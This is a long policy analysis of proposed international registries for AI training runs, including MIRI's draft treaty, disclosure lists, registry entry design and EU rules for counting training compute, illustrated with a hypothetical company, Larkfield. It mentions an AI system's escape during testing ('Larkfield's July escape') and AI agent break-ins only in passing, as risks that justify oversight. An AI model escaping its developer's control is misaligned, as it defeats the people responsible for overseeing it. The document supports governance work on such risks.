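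At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an international group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao called on governments to register AI models and training runs above set compute or capability thresholds. Registration would be national, but a country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met global standards. The statement did not give numbers for the thresholds or specify who would carry out the audit. The proposal goes further than the scientists' letter of October 2026, whose register would list only incidents.

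Chinese policy proposals have mostly focused on matters other than registries. In July 2025 the government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presented mainly as a way to share AI technology and coordinate rules. However, Belfield lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that base extra scrutiny on training compute.

### A draft treaty with prior approval

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, goes much further. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a draft treaty to prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that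 their numbers are guesses.

Before the book, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed banning AI development above an agreed amount of compute and negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. MIRI's draft adds a detailed procedure for the training runs that would remain legal.

Article IV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* divides training runs by size. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Governments must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start, and must ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, however the developer describes it. This rule addresses the many large models whose parameters developers have already released. No treaty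 could recall those models, but one could forbid anyone to improve them substantially.

Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The government files a report with a new International Superintelligence Agency, whether the developer is a ministry, a company or a university. The report contains all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. The government gives the agency's staff supervised access to the training data, with logs of who looked at what and protection against copying. The agency can ask for further documents, and can refuse the run if it does not get enough access.
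3. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval. It can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, and the government can appeal against excessive delay.
4. The agency approves a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. The government reports each change when the developer makes it.
5. While the run is under way, the agency may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs.

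The agency would keep declarations confidential. If it decided that a declared run broke the treaty, it would give every member enough information to judge the matter. A government that discovered a run above the limits would have to stop it and report it. The agency's executive council could vote by a two-thirds majority to allow exceptions, including runs above 10^24, for work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars.

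These thresholds are very low by current standards. Larkfield's cluster would reach the reporting threshold in about seven minutes and the ban threshold in under 12 hours, and its planned run is 200 times over the ban threshold. EngGPT2, the fairly small open model, would need a declaration. Apart from any exceptions, the agency's files would contain no frontier runs, because those would be illegal. A registry that used the reporting procedure without the ban would need a much higher threshold.

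The article would create a licensing regime, because a developer could not start until the agency had agreed or the deadline had passed. Under a rule that required only notice, such as the quarterly reporting that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a company could go ahead even if no official had read its filing. Treating silence as approval makes the licence less strict, and there is a precedent in the United States, where a drug company may generally begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects. However, the article would let the agency extend its deadline indefinitely, so a government could not count on a run starting after a month.

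The licence would depend on the registry. Inspections would too, because without declarations the agency would have nothing to compare with inspectors' findings. Under Article VII of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency could check declared work by, for example, rerunning it at its own facility. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a developer caught with an undeclared run could face that accusation, which is much more serious than filing late.

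MIRI's technical governance team later revised the draft for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The revision keeps the same thresholds but makes the United States and China the only initial members of the executive council. Silence no longer counts as approval, so inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve each run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body now shares information about declared runs with both governments. The book's version relies on states trusting an international agency, while the revision is based on the assumption that the United States and China will trust only their own people.

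| Design | Who declares, and to whom | What the record holds | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compute Registry | Cluster owners, to an international consortium | Location and capacity of clusters; customers and their type of use | Standards and a yearly report; possibly control of access later |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Companies, to their own governments, which share information; chip companies, to a common registry | Planned runs and test results; identity and transfers of chips | States that fail the agency's checks cannot import advanced chips in quantity |
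| Certification of jurisdictions | Companies, to their own governments; the international body assesses the governments | A list of certified countries | Uncertified countries lose trade in AI-made goods and chips |
| MIRI draft, book version | Governments, to an international agency | Code, FLOP estimate and access to data for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval, by silence if need be; power to pause; ban above the limits |
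| MIRI draft, revised version | Governments, to a technical body answering to the US and China | The same, with all training data in the report | Written approval by US and Chinese inspectors; power to pause; ban above the limits |

### Objections to the draft treaty

The most obvious objection is that no major government wants this treaty. *An International Agreement* concedes that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to halt AI development. Scher and his co-authors reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. That may be true of leaders who accept that estimate. But the White House spent much of 2026 arguing against even state transparency laws, which suggests it is far from persuaded of the danger.

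The treaty's low thresholds would burden people who are nowhere near the frontier. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full rated speed, and those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university laboratory with that equipment could wait longer for the agency than the run would take. The drafters argue that the limit should be cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They would also restrict research, because they expect better methods to make models trained with a given amount of computation more capable over time.

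Size is also an imprecise way to decide which runs to forbid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, acknowledges that some large runs may eventually be safe if developers can make a strong case for them. The power to grant exceptions partly addresses this problem, though two-thirds of the council would have to approve an exception under the book's version, and either superpower could block one under the revision. The imprecision would matter less in a registry without a ban, where listing a harmless run would mean some paperwork.

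Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could control known facilities and new chips at low thresholds, but that finding hidden chips becomes intractable. Satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 H100s, while MIRI's draft would require governments to declare every cluster of more than 16. The drafters would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find the clusters that satellites miss. They also accept that monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because the existing stock is already large enough to matter.

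Another objection is that a state able to inspect data centres, approve training and track researchers could use those powers against its citizens. In *An International Agreement*, MIRI replies that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would give a handful of people unrivalled power. This reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. MIRI admits several other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead and the possible leak of sensitive information through inspections.

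They also argue against waiting until the danger is clearer. Once someone has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. This year's break-ins by AI agents, though not catastrophic, make it harder to assume that controlling training alone will be enough.

MIRI expects governments to adopt the agreement in stages, beginning with voluntary transparency. In one possible early stage, the United States and China would tell each other about major training runs and deployments before they begin. Of MIRI's proposals, this is the closest to a simple registry of runs, and it would come before any ban or licensing. In the same stage, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's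 purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not the models' parameters or algorithms.

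## What would a registry entry contain, and who could see it?

An entry would have to cover a much longer period than the run itself. Larkfield's pre-training takes 14 weeks, but the company plans it for months beforehand, keeps changing the model all summer and may build other models from it for years. A single form sent in February would soon be out of date, so the entry would work better as a file that Larkfield adds to whenever something important changes.

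Two published lists supply most of the contents of a registry entry. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could share before a frontier training run. The list builds on promises sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to assess risks before and during training and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish. McKernon and colleagues drew up the other list for their proposed registry of finished models. Neither proposal deals with an international registry of training runs, so combining the lists into one procedure requires some new design.

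### Before the run

Larkfield can estimate the run's compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that developers have good reason to estimate accurately when a run occupies tens of thousands of chips.

Deciding when a plan is firm enough to declare is harder, and the EU's rule leaves this open. A registry that collected every idea would fill up with runs that never happen. One workable trigger is signing the contract for chips or, for a company with its own data centre, approving the budget. Suppose Larkfield signs for its 60,000 chips on 11 January. It then files a short notice of intent giving a contact, a starting month and a rough size, which is enough for a government testing institute to reserve staff for the summer.

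The full advance notice follows in February. The table lists Belfield's eight items, with an invented answer from Larkfield for each and the main benefits and drawbacks Belfield sees.

| Item | Larkfield's answer | Benefit | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 1 March to 7 June 2027 | Testers and cyber-defence staff can plan; schools and job centres get a warning if the dates are public | Competitors can guess the release date and try to beat it |
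| Expected compute | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | The government knows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Competitors learn about cost and performance |
| Pre-training data | Web text, code and licensed books; no biological sequences; checks for tampering | Evidence about which dangerous abilities the model might gain | Competitors learn of valuable datasets; copyright holders may find evidence for lawsuits |
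| Expected capability | Close to the company's own warning level for cyberattack skills | The government can prepare for the model | Competitors learn about performance and cost |
| Monitoring plan | Tests on a saved copy every two weeks | Reassurance that the company will notice surprises | Details might point hackers to weaknesses |
| Computing cluster | Address, owner, power source and total capacity | The government knows who is responsible and which sites need protection | Competitors learn about cost; attackers learn where to aim |
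| Security measures | Level 3 on the five-level scale of RAND, a US research organisation | The government sees where the company needs help | Full details would expose vulnerabilities |
| Evaluators | One internal team and two outside groups, with eight weeks to work | Testers can prepare, and others can later check whether the company kept its word | Very little, since companies name their evaluators after training anyway |

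Belfield expects the paperwork to be little work, because a company planning such a run already has all this information. His better argument is that the items can be checked against one another. Compute, duration, the amount of data and the expected capability should roughly fit together, and an official can ask questions if they don't. The number of parameters, which is not on his list, would make this check more precise. If Larkfield planned a model with a trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data, the usual rule of thumb would give 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the declared compute. With only 5 trillion tokens it would give 3 × 10^25, and an official should ask what the rest of the compute was for. A company could still file false numbers that are consistent with one another.

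Expected capability is the least reliable item, since it is a company's forecast about a model that does not exist yet. Belfield accepts that training can produce surprises. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing AI risks, including risk assessments before training and before release. Eight measures stood out, including assessment before release but not assessment before training. Depending on the risk, 70% to 86% agreed that assessment before release would work. This is only mild evidence that forecasts are less useful than tests, because few of the experts worked in industry and they assumed that competent regulators would enforce the measures.

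If the registry requires only notice, the government can use the February filing to ask questions, offer help with security and arrange testing, but it can't refuse permission. Belfield's plan for national regulation would eventually add that power, modelled on the approval already needed for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A regulator with that power would want much more information. The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for a full specification of the model's architecture and training data, and anything else relevant to its training or likely performance.

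McKernon and colleagues considered registration at this early stage and decided against it for now, because a developer cannot yet report test results or the compute that fine-tuning will take, and many models go through rounds of development without ever being released. But they point out that drug companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and that pesticide makers must register before manufacturing. They accept that a model could do harm before release, through theft or a loss of control during testing. Larkfield's July escape is an example of this risk. McKernon and colleagues think governments should eventually track models during development.

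### While the run is under way

Larkfield should not have to report every adjustment. McKernon and colleagues would require a full new submission for a model that exceeds the best earlier version by about 20% in size, compute or data, and a registry of runs could use the same threshold for changes of plan. Larkfield could then extend its run by two weeks without reporting it, because that would add only 14% to the total. A three-week extension would add 21%, so the company would have to amend its entry.

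Other changes would matter whatever their size, such as adding biological data, moving to another site, or finding that a half-trained copy already does better than the company expected from the finished model. An amendment reporting such a change would let the government test the model earlier or alert its cyber-defence agency while Larkfield could still change its plans.

Runs also stop early, because hardware fails, money runs out or the developer finds a better approach. If Larkfield stopped on 1 May, it would have used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the partly trained model would already be over the threshold in most American rules. The company should therefore report how much compute it had used and whether it had kept a saved copy. Without a report, officials could not tell an abandoned run from one that had moved elsewhere. If Larkfield had deleted every copy, officials could close the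 file and release the testers. Otherwise, the file should stay open, and any later training should count towards the same total.

### Completion and post-training

Pre-training ends on 7 June, and Larkfield replaces its estimates with measured figures. Officials can compare these with the February notice, decide which legal duties apply and start testing.

The entry must stay open through the summer, because post-training can change a model far more than its share of the compute suggests. McKernon and colleagues want the reported total to include fine-tuning and any retraining as well as initial training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a reason to record each stage separately. If a generally capable model cannot yet do some dangerous task, the risk may come from the fine-tuning that teaches it to. Larkfield would note the purpose of each round of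 post-training, and after the July escape the entry would refer to the report in the incident register. With that information, a government could ask for new tests before September.

In September the leaner list takes over. McKernon and colleagues would have the developer register:

- the company's identity and contact details
- the number of parameters, to within 10%
- total compute, also to within 10%
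- the amount of data, to within 5%, and its types, chosen from a list
- a description of the architecture too general for anyone to copy
- the total speed of the computing clusters
- whether outsiders can download the model, its code or its data
- security measures
- the results of any tests the company has run
- the model's purpose, and how the company will monitor it after release

The company already has nearly all the information for a registry entry on file by the time of release. The entry leaves out forecasts, planned dates and data sources, and nobody has to run new tests to complete it.

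McKernon and colleagues disagree most sharply with Belfield over whether a registry should record the cluster's location. They would leave it out, because a list of sites would help saboteurs and spies and make companies resist the whole scheme. Belfield wants at least the home government to know it. Omitting the location is probably right for a registry of finished models, but a registry of runs has more reason to include it, because nobody can visit a run without knowing where it is.

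After release, Larkfield would confirm or correct its entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would put constant pressure on companies and add little, while yearly updates would become outdated. Two updates a year are enough for a finished model, but a training run can begin and end between them, so Larkfield would still need to report at the start, at completion and after major changes.

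### Models built on the first one

By December Larkfield may have a dozen versions of its model, some smaller or specialised. A full entry for each would overload the registry, so McKernon and colleagues group them in families, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with different strengths of the same medicine. The family's entry describes its most capable member, and a minor version needs only a name. Every member must meet the requirements that apply to the strongest, which discourages a company from putting unrelated models in one family. After two years a new model needs a new family, because better methods may by then have made models of the same size much more capable.

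The 20% margin has a loophole. If Larkfield compared each new version only with the one before, it could make each 19% larger than the last and never file a full entry, even though the fourth new version would be twice the size of the original. The registry should measure the increase from the last full entry.

Models that other companies derive from Larkfield's are harder to track. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which AI companies can use to show that they meet the EU's documentation rules, includes a field for the name and version of any earlier model that the new one modifies. Under the accompanying code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model documents only its own changes. That is fair to small firms, but any gaps or errors in the original model's entry would also affect the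 new one. Under the code, companies also keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market.

Developers often fail to carry information forward from one model's documentation to the next when nothing requires them to. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documentation of 41 models whose parameters are available to outsiders, using 24 yes-or-no criteria. They counted an earlier document towards a later model only if the developer stated that the details still applied. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, developers met 28 criteria that they had previously missed, but missed 38 that they had previously met. OLMo 3, from a family known for its openness, lost credit for documenting its training compute, its compute provider and the models it depended on, although its predecessor had met all three criteria. Only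 two of the 41 models met the criterion for training compute. A missed criterion does not mean that a developer was hiding anything, and some reports gave partial figures, but these results suggest that the registry should require developers to mark which parts of the parent model's entry still apply.

### What a rival could work out from three fields

Suppose a competitor saw only Larkfield's compute, its dates and the address of the data centre.

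The competitor can estimate the run's cost from the compute figure alone. It knows from its own work that such chips peak at about 10^15 operations a second and typically sustain 30% to 50% of that, so a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP needs 110 million to 185 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 an hour, Larkfield is spending $220 million to $560 million, not counting staff or failed experiments.

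The competitor could also use the dates to estimate the number of chips from those chip-hours. Fourteen weeks is 2,352 hours, so Larkfield must be using between 47,000 and 79,000 chips. (The true number is 60,000.) The dates would also help the competitor predict the release. If Larkfield's last two models came out 10 and 14 weeks after pre-training ended, the competitor would expect this one between mid-August and mid-September and could hurry its own model out in July.

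With the address, the competitor can estimate the site's spare capacity. Satellite pictures and planning documents might show that the site has 150 megawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the building could hold about 107,000 chips, which leaves 28,000 to 60,000 for other work. Larkfield rents its chips, so the spare ones may belong to somebody else's project. If Larkfield owned the building, the competitor could judge roughly whether Larkfield could start a second large run before June, or how many customers it could serve at launch.

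The dates would be the most valuable field to a commercial rival, because they would allow it to act first, while a spy or saboteur would prefer the address. Belfield doubts that secrecy about the largest sites is worth much, arguing that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier run and that outsiders can often see its power supply from space. But Larkfield's site is much smaller and easier to overlook.

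### Who sees what

Belfield's paper weighs two audiences, the public and the company's home government. For most of the commercially sensitive items he concludes only that somebody must balance the costs against the benefits. An international registry would also have a secretariat, the staff who keep the shared record. One possible division of Larkfield's entry looks like this:

| Field | Public | Secretariat | Home government |
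|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company and run number | The same, with a contact | The same, with named staff |
| Compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Dates | After a delay | Months | Exact days |
| Data | Broad types | Types, with any biological data marked | Amounts, types and main sources |
| Expected capability | Whether the company expects to reach one of its own warning levels | Which warning level | Full assessment |
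| Site | Country | Country and chip supplier | Address and capacity |
| Security | Statement that the company meets its commitments | Security level | Measures in detail |
| Evaluators | Names | Names | Names, access and time allowed |

McKernon and colleagues would give the public much less information, only a page where anyone could check whether a model is registered. They worry that publishing more would expose trade secrets, show criminals how to misuse models and encourage companies to race each other. They also think a private registry would be quicker to set up, partly because it would attract less public scrutiny, though citizens may not see that as an advantage.

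Even that small public page would help enforce the rule against using unregistered models. Each model would have a unique number and a digital certificate, like the ones secure websites use. Businesses that failed to check a model's registration would face fines that rose with their size and the scale of use. Governments would give them 6 to 12 months to learn the rules. The developer of an unregistered model would also risk a fine, either a share of its yearly turnover or a daily sum.

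That check comes too late for a registry of runs, which would need an earlier one. Larkfield's chip supplier is the obvious candidate to do it, since it could ask for a registry number before handing over 60,000 chips. Companies that train in their own data centres would escape this check, as they would escape the customer reports in the Global Compute Registry, so the registry would have to rely on the fine alone to make them register.

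The home government would see the most, a principle some companies already accept. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) describes a policy, updated by Anthropic in 2024, under which the company would share information at three levels, first with its own staff, then with the US government, and then with the public, which would get summaries. Belfield gives a legal reason for going through governments. Competition authorities might object if companies privately shared sensitive plans with a few competitors, but filing with a government or publishing to everyone should avoid the problem.

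Governments do lose secrets, though. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a leak of reported data could expose trade secrets and speed the spread of dangerous capabilities. It can also be unclear which government counts as the home government. Larkfield might have its headquarters in one country and rent chips in another. The registry would need a single rule for such cases, or each government might assume that the other had taken the filing.

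Outside evaluators need different information, because they care less about dates and cost than about what the model might have learned. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a minimal version of this disclosure, in which evaluators learn which topics the developer excluded from the data and which sensitive topics it kept. In a comprehensive version, they get a detailed breakdown and examples from the fine-tuning data. The comprehensive version allows better tests but increases the risk of theft.

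The secretariat's access is the most sensitive, because its staff may come from rival countries and whatever it holds may reach those rivals. It still needs enough detail to compare entries from different governments and notice unusual ones. A cautious design would leave the files with governments and give the secretariat only an index of runs. This would be safer, but the secretariat could do little with the index beyond counting runs.

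### Ways of revealing less

The simplest method is to report ranges instead of exact figures, as the EU form already does. If Larkfield sold its model in Europe, the EU's AI Office could ask for the compute to two significant figures and the training time in days. A national regulator would get only the compute's order of magnitude, 10^26, and a training time of "3–6 months". Businesses building on the model would get neither the compute nor the training time. The AI Office and the national regulator could request only the items they strictly needed.

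Reporting compute as a range protects the company by making its training costs harder to estimate. With a band from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the top of a competitor's cost estimate would be ten times the bottom, even before accounting for uncertainty about how efficiently the chips worked. But the same band would hide a sixfold increase from one model to the next, from 1.5 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26, which other governments would want to know about. Officials would also lose the ability to check the compute, parameter and data figures against one another, since a false figure could still fall inside the range. Narrower bands are a reasonable compromise if their edges match the legal thresholds.

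Delayed publication protects the dates best. The home government would see Larkfield's notice in February 2027, and the public would see it a year after training began. By then the model would be on sale, so its release date would already be public. People could still compare what the company promised with what it did, but they would lose the advance warning. That warning is Belfield's main reason for publishing dates, since schools, universities and job centres cannot prepare for a release they learn about afterwards. The delay should also end on a fixed date rather than at release, because otherwise the notice for a model that a company kept for itself would never be published.

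A sealed cryptographic commitment hides a company's declaration at first but prevents the company from changing it later. Larkfield writes its declaration, *m*, and adds a long random number, *r*, which it keeps secret. It puts both through a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and files only the result, *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*). Nobody can feasibly work out the declaration from *c*, and Larkfield cannot feasibly find a different declaration that produces the same *c*. When Larkfield later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result against *c*.

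Without the random number, a rival could try every plausible declaration until one matched. With 100 possible compute figures, 365 starting dates and 100 possible lengths, there are only 3.65 million combinations, which a laptop could test in seconds. Larkfield could also seal each field separately and later reveal the compute without revealing the site.

The EU form has a distantly similar field for a secure hash, but the hash identifies a finished model and doesn't seal a declaration about a run.

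Until Larkfield opens the seal, nobody else can use the contents to plan tests, check a threshold or spot an inconsistency, though rivals can see that a large run is coming. Opening it proves that the company has not changed its declaration since sealing it, but the declaration may have been false from the start. A dishonest company could also seal several versions and later open whichever suited it best, so the registry would have to accept only one for each numbered run.

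Seals would be most useful between governments. The home government could hold Larkfield's exact figures while the secretariat held the sealed string. If another state later questioned the run, the secretariat could ask the home government for the declaration and check whether anyone had altered it since February. The registry's rules would have to specify when the secretariat may ask and what happens if the government refuses.

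## How is the computation in a training run counted?

A developer can estimate the compute of a training run from the chips used, or from the model and its training data. In 2024 *Training Compute Thresholds* noted that no standard method existed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has since set out both calculations and listed what to include. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. They are the obvious starting point for an international registry, but the Commission wrote them to classify models, and listing runs sometimes requires a different total.

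### Counting from the chips

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *H* × *L* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *H* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, *L* is the length of the run in seconds, and *U* is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. Take a run somewhat larger than Larkfield's, with 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second and work for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run uses

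100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer does the sum for each period and adds the results.

Contracts and logs give the number of chips and the dates, but utilisation is harder to determine. The Commission assumed 50% in its own examples, which would put this run at 3.9 × 10^26. The guidelines don't define utilisation, but the formula works only if it means the share of peak speed. Monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip is doing anything, and a chip can be busy 95% of the time while working at about a third of its peak speed. A developer that put 95% into the formula would report 7.4 × 10^26, 2.7 times the correct figure.

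### Counting from the model

The other estimate uses the rule of thumb for ordinary language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training a model takes about 6*PD* FLOP, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed in training. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 5 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

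The formula should include only active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Many large models contain blocks of parameters called experts and use only a few of them for each token. If the example model had 5 trillion parameters in total but used 1 trillion for each token, a developer who entered the larger number would get 1.5 × 10^27 operations, five times the correct figure. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every token uses every parameter. For other models, developers can calculate the operations in one forward and backward pass and multiply by the number of passes.

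The shortcut also omits part of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, and this part grows with the length of the passage. The Commission treats it as negligible when a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it can take in at once. That test looks too loose, because every large model passes it. In a dense trillion-parameter model with 100 layers that uses the standard method, the omitted part can add about 6% to the count when passages are 10,000 tokens long and more than 50% when they are 100,000. Developers often use methods that need less computation for long passages, so the actual addition is usually smaller.

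### Why the estimates differ, and how much error to accept

For the example run, the estimate from the model is about 10% higher than the one from the chips. The chips can't have done less arithmetic than the training required, so one of the inputs must be wrong. Perhaps the chips averaged nearly 39% of peak instead of 35%, or the run processed fewer tokens than the developer planned.

Chip logs can also give a higher count than the formula, because chips do work that the formula omits. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculated all of them, the chips would perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the logs would total 4 × 10^26 operations instead of 3 × 10^26. The Commission excludes this recomputation, so a developer working from chip logs should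 subtract it. Crashes also add to the logs, since the software returns to the last saved copy and repeats the lost work. The guidelines do not mention crashes, but losing five days out of 90 would change the total by less than 6%.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is within 30%. A run reported at 3.0 × 10^26 could therefore have used anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^26, which covers both estimates of the example run. The Commission asks for two significant digits, but with this margin the second adds little information.

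*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that the exact method isn't critical, because the compute used for the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% difference is about ten weeks of growth. This reasoning is good enough for spotting frontier runs, but it doesn't help with a run close to a legal threshold. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP could end up using 1.04 × 10^26, and its estimate would still have been acceptable.

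A registry should probably accept a 30% error in an advance notice, then require a figure within 10% at the end of the run, when the developer has measured everything. McKernon and colleagues chose 10% for finished models. The registry could also require notice whenever the top of the estimated range reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 and a 30% margin, this would cover any planned run with a best estimate above about 7.7 × 10^25, so developers would gain nothing by lowering their estimates to slightly below the threshold.

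### Reinforcement learning

Decisions about what to include can change the total by far more than 30%. The Commission wants developers assessing whether a model poses systemic risk to count all compute that contributed to its capabilities. For smaller models, they count only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. The Commission excludes testing, as well as experiments that help only by teaching the staff something. A laboratory could use more compute on such experiments than on the final run without increasing the model's total.

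The Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 10^13 tokens of answers during this stage. Generating them takes a forward pass for each token, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training on them takes another 6 × 10^25. If a second model of the same size grades the answers, reading them takes 2 × 10^25 more. Under the Commission's general rule, the compute for training on the answers clearly counts, and the compute for generating them almost certainly does. The compute used to train the grader doesn't count, but the guidelines don't specify whether to include the compute used to run it. The general rule suggests that developers should, since the grades shape the model. The stage therefore adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP if running the grader is excluded, or 10^26 if it is included.

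*Training Compute Thresholds* would avoid the problem by counting only pre-training. It gives three reasons: the research linking compute to performance measured only pre-training, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute (14% in the largest case it cites), and companies fine-tune the same model so often that the total would keep changing. The 1% figure is out of date, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. In the example above, it adds at least 27% to the pre-training total. However, the same paper cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a stage that used 1% of the compute could have that effect, a regulator would learn very little about the effect from including that compute in the total.

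### Learning from other models

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has produced. If the data is private, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any data the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards everything, none of that compute counts.

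Compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count either, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public material. That is reasonable for text that a developer finds online, but less so for text that the developer generated and posted there itself, a case the guidelines don't address. If the trillion-parameter model generated 10^13 tokens, that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and publishing the text might remove all of that compute from the next model's total. A registry could close this gap by making developers count the compute used to produce any data they generated or paid for, whether or not the data is public.

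In distillation, a related technique, a new model (the student) learns to imitate another model (the teacher). For example, training a student with 10^11 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the trillion-parameter model were the teacher and privately generated a tenth of those tokens, the total would rise to 8 × 10^24, which is under the EU threshold. If it generated all of them, the total would be 2.6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, so neither total includes the 3 × 10^26 FLOP that went into training it, even though much of the student's ability came from the teacher.

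Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would also produce absurd results, because a tiny model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would count as a frontier run. A registry could more simply leave the teacher's compute out of the total and require the student's entry to name the teacher.

### Abandoned, resumed and merged runs

Suppose a developer abandons a run after 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, deletes the model and starts again from scratch with a better method, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the finished model's total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because the failed run contributed only what the staff learned from it. If the second run had started from a saved copy of the first, the total would be 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This method of counting makes sense for judging a model, but a registry of runs should still list the abandoned run.

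A pause in training doesn't reset the count. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. A company that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP in spring and another 6 × 10^25 on the same model in autumn has therefore used 1.2 × 10^26, although neither half would cross a threshold of 10^26. The rule prevents developers from splitting a run to avoid notice, but it also has a weakness, because small updates accumulate. A model that started at 9 × 10^24 and received monthly updates of 2 × 10^23 would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 in the sixth month, with no sudden change in what it could do.

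Merging means combining the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them. It takes hardly any compute, but the Commission counts the training behind all the parameters that are combined. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Distillation can also pass on what earlier models learned, but the training of those models is not counted.

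The guidelines also don't specify how to count the computation in merged models that share an ancestor. If a developer pre-trains one model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10^23 FLOP each and merges them, the total is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the shared pre-training counts once and 1.62 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts twice. It should surely count once, because the chips did that work only once.

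### Changing someone else's model

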